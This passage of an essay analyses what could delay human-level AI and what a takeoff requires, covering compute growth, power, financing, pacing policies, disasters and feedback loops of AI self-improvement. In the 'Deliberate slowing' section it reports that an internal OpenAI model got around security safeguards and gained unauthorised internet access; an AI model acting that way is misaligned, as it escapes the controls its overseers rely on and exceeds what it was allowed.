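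None of this depends on a date, and Chalmers did not think hardware trends could provide one. He saw software as the main obstacle and thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A bound of several centuries also suits a philosophical argument, since a sceptic who rejects 2030 may well accept 2300. Chalmers's own forecast was earlier. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

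These bounds allow 300 years for human-level AI, 50 more for AI+ and 10 more for AI++, which puts superintelligence in 2370. Only a sixth of that wait, 60 years, comes after human-level AI. Someone who accepts the premises and expects a delay of centuries should therefore still expect superintelligence within a human lifetime after human-level AI arrives.

### Centuries or never

People who think human-level AI is centuries away still accept that it is possible. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that no known law of physics ruled out even Kurzweil's singularity, and that it might happen if humanity survived long enough. The claim that human-level AI will never arrive needs a separate argument, because even slow progress, if steady, eventually reaches any finite goal.

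The best-known argument of this kind comes from John Lucas and later Roger Penrose. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and Lucas and Penrose held that people can see the truth of such statements while a machine cannot. Their argument assumes that human reasoning is consistent, which is doubtful. John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if Searle is right, a machine could still do everything people can do. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on bodily know-how that no set of explicit rules can capture. His objection applies far more to the rule-based programs of the 1970s than to systems that learn from examples. More recently, Jobst Landgrebe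 and Barry Smith have argued that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to reproduce. But aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and a machine may likewise not have to reproduce a brain to match its abilities.

Hutter assumes the opposite, that a computer could in principle simulate everything in nature, including the human mind. If that is true, human-level AI will eventually arrive unless people stop trying to build it or die out.

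### What would have to happen now

In 2008, slow progress was enough to justify a forecast of centuries. After the progress of the last few years, a wait that long would require a hard ceiling on what AI can do, a ban lasting generations or a collapse of industrial civilisation.

Physical limits are unlikely to be the obstacle. Hutter notes that today's computers are very far from the physical limits on computation, and the human brain shows that human-level intelligence can fit inside a skull. The obstacle would have to be the methods. Models might never learn on the job or develop good judgement about research, however large they became. People, even with help from AI systems, would then also have to go more than a hundred years without finding a better method. That is longer than the entire history of AI as a field, which is only 70 years old.

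A ban would have to work in every country capable of building advanced AI, and keep working as computers became cheaper. If it had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.7%. Hutter, like Chalmers, thought that people's unwillingness to go ahead was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, though still not very likely. He compared the political difficulty with that of acting on climate change. Paul Christiano wants a pause until safety research catches up, but such a pause could be much shorter than a century.

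To delay AI by centuries, a collapse would have to be deeper and longer than any in modern history. The survivors would have to lose the ability to make advanced chips and fail for several generations to recover it. A war that destroyed the main chip factories might delay AI by only a decade or two, because engineers would still have the designs and the published research, and would know from experience that the methods work.

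## What could delay progress, and by how much?

Most known obstacles would delay human-level AI by months or a few years. A delay of decades would require something that holds progress back year after year, such as an enforced international halt, a necessary method that nobody finds, or a collapse in the growth of computing power.

David Chalmers, whose loose bounds allowed centuries for human-level AI, sorted the possible obstacles into three classes, which Hutter summarises. Structural obstacles lie in intelligence itself or in the process of improving it. Intelligence may have an upper limit, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or researchers may get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change improves the design but a very different design would be better. Correlation obstacles arise when gains in one ability, such as programming, don't carry over to others. Manifestation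 obstacles prevent people from building an AI they otherwise could. They include disasters, disinclination (people decide not to build it) and active prevention (others stop them from building it).

An upper limit on intelligence could rule out superhuman AI but not human-level AI, since human brains already exist. Today's methods may also be a local maximum, in which case improving them would never lead to the next set of methods. Diminishing returns already affect AI research, but companies have made up for them by using far more computing power every year. How much diminishing returns slow progress therefore depends on whether computing power keeps growing.

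### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete. They assume that horizons depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

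dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

With β above zero, a given amount of experimenting brings a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but ever more slowly. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power doubled half as often, time horizons would too.

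Whitfill and colleagues applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown starts.

We can apply the same rule to the extrapolation that started from an 80% horizon of three hours in May 2026 and doubled it every four months.

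| 80% horizon required | Growth continues | Growth halves in January 2027 | Growth halves in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | August 2029 | April 2028 |
| One working year | July 2029 | January 2032 | January 2030 |
| Three working years | January 2030 | January 2033 | January 2031 |
| A hundred working years | September 2031 | June 2036 | June 2034 |

Halving the growth rate can at most double the remaining time, so it can't turn a forecast of a few years into one of thirty. To move the working-year date to 2046, growth would have to drop in January 2027 to about an eighth of its present rate.

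*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If growth slowed to a quarter of its previous rate in January 2029, the working-year horizon would arrive in January 2031 and the hundred-year horizon in late 2039. If horizons were doubling only every seven months before the slowdown, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, the dates would be 2040 and 2055. So a thirty-year wait is possible on this argument, but only if compute growth slows sharply, the recent faster pace of horizon growth doesn't last, and human-level AI needs a very long horizon.

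The proportional rule may also exaggerate the effect of a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single straight-line slope, on logarithmic scales, explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the families. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat at the top.

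Their main model also leaves researchers' labour out of algorithmic progress, which excludes by assumption the possibility that AI could sustain acceleration through better software alone. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that something else matters too, although extra computing power for experiments could be part of it. If AI researchers can partly replace experiments, a slowdown in computing would delay progress less than the table implies.

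### Chips, power and money

Computing power is still growing fast. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would go from a quarter of the total to all of it in about three years. At threefold growth, this would take between seven and eight years. Their growth will therefore eventually have to slow to the pace of chip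 production, possibly as early as 2028. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's plans for 2027 could already mean growth of 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

Customers also compete with researchers for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold. A company short of chips may have to move some from research to serving customers, though it can also raise prices and buy more chips.

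Another source of growth in training compute, longer training runs, is about to run out. Companies have lengthened the runs for their largest models about 1.4-fold a year, which has supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Training runs should reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced the lost third, the remaining wait under the proportional rule would be 50% longer, but companies could make up for it by training on more chips at once.

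Electricity supply is already delaying data centres in the United States. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Buyers of transformers, the equipment that changes voltage between the grid and a data centre, used to wait 24 to 30 months and now wait four or five years. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centres.

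These problems would probably delay AI by less than their severity suggests. Suppose computing capacity was due to grow 2.5-fold in a year, but half of the planned additions failed to arrive. Capacity would grow 1.75-fold instead and end the year about five months behind schedule. If this happened every year, growth would be about 40% slower and the remaining wait about 60% longer. That hasn't happened so far. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

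Local opposition to data centres could become more serious. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, recounts that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion after votes on data centres in November 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats then called for a national moratorium on building new data centres. Yet the utility Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan, and another utility, Oncor, planned to spend more. A two-year moratorium would delay American capacity by at most about two years, and less if companies built abroad or if the ban exempted sites already under construction.

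Money is harder to judge because the amounts are so large. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion, and The Information puts the total investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. Anthropic spends on computing at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, which has been quadrupling each year. It raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That would pay for about two years of computing at the current rate, but less than one year if that growth continued.

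Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The risk is greater later in the decade. Investors usually prefer to raise their stakes in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before going further. Epoch AI expects this to slow the growth of computing power, because larger projects take longer to build and investors must therefore wait longer between checks.

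Training data might also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* warns that future models won't have a fresh supply of human-written text comparable to the one this decade's models used. Companies can filter old text better, generate new text or train models on problems that a computer can mark, so a data shortage is more likely to hold back abilities that are hard to check than to halt progress in all abilities.

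Predictions that computing growth is about to slow have been wrong before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the best-known model of 2012, and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, finds that computing power, investment, data and energy can probably all keep growing until 2030. Growth could quite possibly halve after that, which would delay the harder milestones by a few years.

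### When some abilities lag behind

AI research could slow even with plenty of chips, because some research judgements are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of judgement within research taste. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large model. AI can practise this because results from the large model eventually show whether it was right. The other is knowing whether the score being improved measures anything useful, which is much harder to check.

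If both skills improve at the rapid rate that the AI Futures Project assumes, the model predicts top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This large gap between the two skills delays TED-AI by only 20 months because the faster-improving skill keeps speeding up the rest of the work.

The result holds only if the slower skill keeps improving. The strongest kind of technical obstacle would be a skill that AI couldn't learn at all by present methods. The delay would then last until somebody found a new method, and we can't predict from trends how long that would take.

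### Deliberate slowing

Until 2026, disinclination to advance AI was mostly hypothetical. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The same month, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

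OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. But the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship model.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which it will extend if safety work hasn't progressed enough. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing speed limits of this kind into law, with an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen.

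Forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable.

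| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days (for dangerous capabilities generally) | – | – |
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion as a whole | – | – |

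The six-week delay has so little effect because other research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period works better because it applies to every new AI model, but researchers still keep working with the previous one, which is only a little worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay progress by 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each one. Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless.

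A cap on computing power has a larger effect because it cuts an input to all capabilities research, whichever model the researchers use. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to this research. Reducing that share to 15% cuts it a little more than fourfold. A company whose computing power quadruples every year would need about a year to make up the loss, which agrees with their estimate.

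Competition limits how long any one company or country can wait. Amodei says American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. If the whole American industry stopped, other countries could catch up within about a year, unless export controls on chips slowed them. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China, and wants a pause as soon as possible to start negotiating that agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

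The bills before Congress wouldn't impose a delay of many years either. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. A company could still use an unreleased model for its own research, so a rule that covers only release wouldn't necessarily delay the next model by much.

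The third, the SAFE AI Act, is the only one of the three aimed directly at the pace of progress. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated before then. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Under such a law, states could add further delays.

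Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, have proposed a limit on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit could postpone superhuman AI indefinitely without affecting when human-level AI arrives.

### War, depression and pandemic

Disasters mostly cause a one-off loss of time, after which growth can resume. Computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, so destroying half of the world's AI chips would set it back about nine months. Destroying nine tenths would set it back two and a half years, provided factories could still replace them at the old rate.

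A war over Taiwan is the most serious case because it could destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. The machines and skilled workers needed to make those chips elsewhere are scarce. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers could still use them to improve algorithms, so a war that stopped the supply of new chips for five years would probably delay AI by less than five years. A wider war that also destroyed data centres and the suppliers of chipmaking equipment might delay it by a decade or more.

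A depression would delay progress by cutting investment. Spending on AI infrastructure should exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. Such a crash might halt new data centres for several years, though it would also leave many chips that researchers could use cheaply. American output took about seven years to regain its 1929 level during the Great Depression, so a delay of five to ten years is a reasonable guess for a very bad case.

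A pandemic like Covid-19 would hardly delay progress, since AI research and chip production both continued during Covid-19. A far deadlier one could shut down factories and power stations, with effects closer to those of a major war.

### Ten conditions for 2043

The best-known attempt to combine such obstacles into one number is *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly any human job, including physical ones, for $25 an hour or less. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

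| Condition | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
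| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is 0.4%. Most of the reduction comes from the first five conditions, since the five possible derailments alone would leave a 38% chance of success. The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the individual probabilities. It would be 11% if every condition had an 80% chance, and 60% if every condition had a 95% chance.

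Critics objected that the conditions aren't really separate hurdles, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Much better algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips. The critics compared the calculation to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers will be above average. That chance is one half, but requiring each number to be above average would give 1 in 32.

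Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. That makes the multiplication valid, but it doesn't help if the list includes steps that transformative AI doesn't require. An AI that learned no faster than a person could still be transformative, because companies can run thousands of copies in parallel, each faster than a human thinks. It could also automate AI research first and then help design the robots.

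Their best counterexample was driving, and one of them also mentioned teaching children to swim. Traffic simulations are imperfect and real accidents are expensive, so developers can't teach a car to drive overnight by running a million copies. Other physical skills have the same problem. This is a good reason to expect delays in robotics, but AI doesn't need robots to reach human level at nearly all *cognitive* tasks.

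The 16% for running costs drew the most criticism. It rests on an estimate that a computer needs one to ten million operations to match one signal between two brain cells. Critics pointed out that by this measure GPT-3 had the computing power of a brain with about 1,000 neurons, fewer than many insects have. They also noted that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation the estimate implied. The two authors denied expecting GPT-3 to behave like such a brain. Still, the estimate seems unlikely to be a useful guide to running costs if it fails for tasks that AI already does.

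By late 2026, most of the technical estimates look far too low for cognitive work. If we leave out robots and give each of the other four technical conditions a 90% chance, the total probability rises to about 25%, even with the estimates for all five derailments unchanged. Those estimates should be lower too. If human-level AI would otherwise arrive around 2030, a war or depression would have to delay it by 13 years to keep it from arriving by 2043, and most disasters wouldn't last nearly that long.

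### Delays of years and delays of decades

Several obstacles together could push the near scenario well past 2033. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that current trends would produce human-level AI in 2030. Slower growth in computing power might add three years, a lag in research judgement two, a cap on computing power one, and a severe depression or a war over chips another five. These delays add up to eleven years, which moves the date to 2041. The sum is only approximate, because slower growth would also lengthen some of the other delays. Even with all of them, human-level AI would arrive about five years earlier than in the thirty-year scenario.

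Waiting periods, power shortages, local bans on data centres and delayed training runs can't turn a near-term forecast into a thirty-year one unless they become much more severe or widespread. A lasting slowdown in the growth of computing power could do so only if AI also failed to speed up its own development and human-level AI needed much more computing power than present trends suggest.

If today's methods cannot produce some essential ability, progress could be delayed by decades without any disaster or political decision. An international halt could also delay progress by decades if governments kept enforcing it as chips became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. As of late 2026, a halt is less likely to begin soon than a delay from a missing ability, because no such agreement exists and Anthropic's head opposes even a temporary pause. The chance of a missing ability is harder to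 estimate, since AI could keep improving at everything else for years before anyone knew the ability was missing.

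## Which technologies must advance quickly for a takeoff?

The slow improvement of most technologies other than AI probably doesn't rule out a takeoff, though some critics think it does. A takeoff could begin with rapid progress in AI software alone, given a large supply of chips and networks that let them work together. Sensors and robots would become important later, once AI began to expand physical industry.

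In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann made the critics' case by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and most vaccines. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point to computers and the birth-control pill but little else in his lifetime that had changed life as much. He accused believers in a singularity of applying Moore's law, which describes computer chips, to medicine and nanotechnology, where nothing similar was happening.

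The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, accepted much of this. Its reply, *What Singularity?*, concedes that a middle-class family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as a modern one. It blames this on public opposition to visible technologies such as nuclear power, and notes that computing, which met little opposition, advanced tremendously. A follow-up, *ESP*, adds that a takeoff needs AI more intelligent than people, not flying cars or a cure for cancer, and that computers and software were the technologies advancing fastest.

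Yudkowsky (2007) had already separated the two ideas that Nordmann ran together. "Accelerating change" is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, perhaps along smooth curves. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which intelligent minds design more intelligent ones. The two ideas conflict if taken far enough, because extending Moore's law to 2099 assumes that the arrival of superhuman AI would not speed up progress in chips. Nordmann's comparison is decent evidence against accelerating change but has little bearing on an intelligence explosion, which could start even if most other technologies did not advance.

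### The argument step by step

The full reply to Nordmann has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A takeoff begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI, and it spreads when AI does most of the work of improving other technologies.
2. To do all this, an AI needs hardware to run on, software to think with, sensors to perceive the world, actuators (motors, grippers and other devices that move things) to act on it, and networks to coordinate its parts and copies.
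3. Each of these five technologies is already good enough or soon will be.
4. Once they are good enough, AI can speed up progress in everything else.
5. So a takeoff does not require technology as a whole to be accelerating beforehand.

The conclusion would hold even if the five technologies were improving slowly. Their pace affects only whether a takeoff will happen soon.

The claim that AI could then speed up everything else is the most doubtful. Nordmann's essay gives the example of a "lab on a chip" that takes many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Doctors already had more data than they could use, so the device would help patients little without advances in pathology and other fields. AI could supply some of the missing understanding by thinking about the data, but medical research also requires years of watching patients, which AI could not so easily supply.

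No single writer seems to have made this argument with all five technologies, so the version above is a reconstruction. Parts of it are much older. In *Sensors*, Saffo (1997) divided the history of computing into decades, each shaped by a device that had suddenly become cheap. Cheap microprocessors gave the 1980s processing power, and cheap lasers gave the 1990s fast networks. Saffo expected cheap sensors next, then "effectors" (actuators), so that machines could both perceive and change the physical world. Saffo covered four of the five technologies, leaving out software, and made no claim about a takeoff.

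In notes for a talk, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named "networked sensors/effectors/logic" as one of four paths to the singularity (Vinge 2010). Vinge (2011) broke this path down into embedded processors, sensors, effectors, data storage and the networks between them. On this path, everyday objects can identify and locate themselves, and superhuman intelligence emerges from the whole network. Vinge listed AI as a separate path and did not suggest that the networked components were the only technologies a takeoff requires.

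Peter Voss, who was trying to build AGI at his own company, took the boldest position among early writers on AGI. He wrote that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented" and expected success in less than ten years (Voss, 2006). He was wrong about the date and probably about the technology too, since the transformer only appeared in 2017. He did foresee that hardware would limit how fast an AI could improve.

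In 2010, Ben Goertzel argued that AI should come before other transformative technologies because it was the quickest route to a takeoff. He thought AI progress was limited by thought, whereas other routes have to wait for slow physical experiments. A biologist testing whether a drug lengthens life has to wait for the mice to grow old, for example, while a programmer can often test an idea the same day. Goertzel also held that AI's arrival date depends on effort, so forecasting it partly means predicting how hard people will try.

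He underestimated how much AI research would rely on experiments, for which companies now buy enormous numbers of chips. But these experiments run on computers, so they take hours or months and can run in parallel. Recent figures for computing power support his point about effort.

### Hardware and software

An AI needs hardware for all its thinking, including controlling a robot. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the computing power that a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year after inflation, according to Epoch AI. It doubled every 1.7 years, only slightly faster than Moore's law. Total computing power is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports annual growth of 2.5-fold in the AI chips sold each quarter and fivefold in the computation used to train leading language models.

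Higher spending explains most of the difference between 1.49-fold and 2.5-fold. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year and the total sold grows 2.5-fold, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for about 56% of the growth and better value for 44%. (The two measurements cover slightly different years, so the split is approximate.)

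AI has therefore advanced while chips improved at a fairly ordinary rate, and even that rate has lasted longer than some expected. The economist John Quiggin thought in Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) that the chip industry's plans left room for perhaps a 100-fold gain in computing power. With a doubling every two years, the industry would have reached that limit by about 2018.

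Software is improving faster than hardware, with algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that changes made after training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a further 5- to 30-fold increase in computation would.

A company can also use a better algorithm almost immediately on all the chips it already owns, whereas it has to wait for a factory to make a better chip in large numbers. This is the main reason to expect a takeoff to start with software. Software progress still depends on chips, because researchers need them to find out which algorithms work.

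### Sensors and actuators

An AI that does AI research gets its information from code, data and test results, so it needs no cameras or microphones. Sensors matter for work in the physical world, including experiments in most other sciences.

Sensors have no standard measure of progress comparable to computing per dollar. Saffo wrote in 1997 that a video camera with its circuitry cost manufacturers about $9, that a motion sensor on a chip could be made for a couple of dollars, and that the price of satellite positioning systems had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to under $500. An ordinary phone now contains all three. For many jobs, the harder part is interpreting what the sensors detect. When the traffic lights failed in San Francisco, Waymo's cars needed better ways of deciding what to do at a dark intersection more than they needed better cameras.

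Actuators are probably the least advanced of the five. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth in physical industry to begin after rapid progress in AI and to be slower, partly because of robots. They roughly guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms every year or less.

Dexterity is a particular weakness. The investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted in 2021 that AI would probably still struggle in 2041 with creativity, empathy and physical work that needs precise hand-eye coordination. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* disputes all three and mentions robots that learned remarkable dexterity in simulation. Lee's doubts about creativity now look badly mistaken, since AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. His doubts about dexterity have held up better, although most factory jobs don't require hands as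 versatile as a person's.

### Networks

Developers train a large model by dividing the calculation among many thousands of chips, which exchange partial results throughout. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle, so bandwidth inside a data centre is essential to building superhuman AI with present methods. NVIDIA's 2022 generation of AI chips could exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and the 2024 generation doubled that. Bandwidth between data centres becomes important when no single site has enough electricity for a whole training run.

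Coordinating finished AI systems takes far less bandwidth. Suppose a million copies of a model each write 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. Together they produce 400 megabytes a second, less than a two-thousandth of what one of the 2022 chips could exchange. Networks are already fast enough for a very large team of AI researchers that communicate in text.

For physical work, delay can matter more than bandwidth. Saffo described a plan to cover the front edge of a fighter's wing with tiny flaps that would respond to turbulence. Even an infinitely fast computer in the fuselage would have reacted too late, because signals cannot travel faster than light, so each flap needed its own processor and sensor. Fast-moving robots also need some computing power on board, which a better connection to a distant data centre can't fully replace.

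The table compares the five. The five-year figures simply continue the present rates.

| Technology | Recent pace | Gain in five years | Does superhuman thinking need it? | Does physical production need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: computing per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | 7-fold | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware: computing power sold | 2.5-fold a year | 98-fold | Yes | Yes |
| Software | About 3-fold a year | About 240-fold | Yes | Yes |
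| Sensors | No standard measure | – | Only for physical experiments | Yes |
| Actuators | Doubling every 1–4 years (a guess) | 2- to 32-fold | Only for physical experiments | Yes, but people can do the work at first |
| Networks between chips | Doubled from 2022 to 2024 | About 6-fold | Yes | Yes |

Superhuman thinking depends mostly on the technologies that are improving fastest. It needs robots and laboratory instruments only for questions that can't be settled on a computer, and people can run the experiments for it.

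### Software first, then chips

Davidson and colleagues divide a possible takeoff into three feedback loops, which would probably start one after another. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the mines and machines that supply them.

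They expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI companies, and many experiments are physical. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots and involves a vast range of jobs.

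| Loops running | Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Also research at chip companies | Many months, to make the new chips in quantity | 75% | 10^18-fold |
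| All three | Also mining, construction and factory work | Years, to build chip factories | 90% | 10^23-fold |

These estimates are very rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column shows how far each combination could advance before reaching physical limits. At the present rate of threefold improvement a year, software alone would take about 25 years to reach its limit.

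The chance of acceleration depends on how hard new improvements are to find. If doubling total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress speeds up. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows again after the initial boost from automation. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

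In a simple model, this number determines whether software progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, so the amount of research done each month rises in proportion to software efficiency. If the number is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. If it is 3.6, each doubling takes 39% less time. If it is 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow.

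Research on chips has historically brought larger returns, with each doubling of research inputs producing about five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs included equipment and experiments as well as thought, so AI labour alone would achieve less. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

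Which technologies must advance quickly depends largely on the returns to software research. If those returns are high, a takeoff can go far on existing chips through better software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's estimate from March 2025 that this would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and could fit as many as ten. At the time, three years of progress meant roughly a thousandfold increase in effective computation, about the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

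If the returns are low, hardware, and perhaps robots, must also improve quickly. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that even software and chip research together would not be enough. In that case, progress would start at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerate only as robots built more chip factories. They also consider a mixed case, in which software improves a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls, and further AI progress depends on better and more plentiful chips.

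METR's findings at Anthropic fit the idea that software advances first, but they can't show whether the software loop would keep accelerating by itself, because Anthropic's researchers still direct much of the work and its supply of chips keeps growing.

### Whether a takeoff needs robots

AI could greatly expand physical production before it had capable robots, by directing human workers. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage of industrial growth, people follow instructions from AI. For instance, a novice with a camera and an earpiece might repair a machine while an AI watched and explained each step. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

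That estimate seems optimistic, since better instructions don't make concrete set faster and many factories already run close to capacity. But it shows why a takeoff could start before robots have good hands, because billions of people can already do the manual work.

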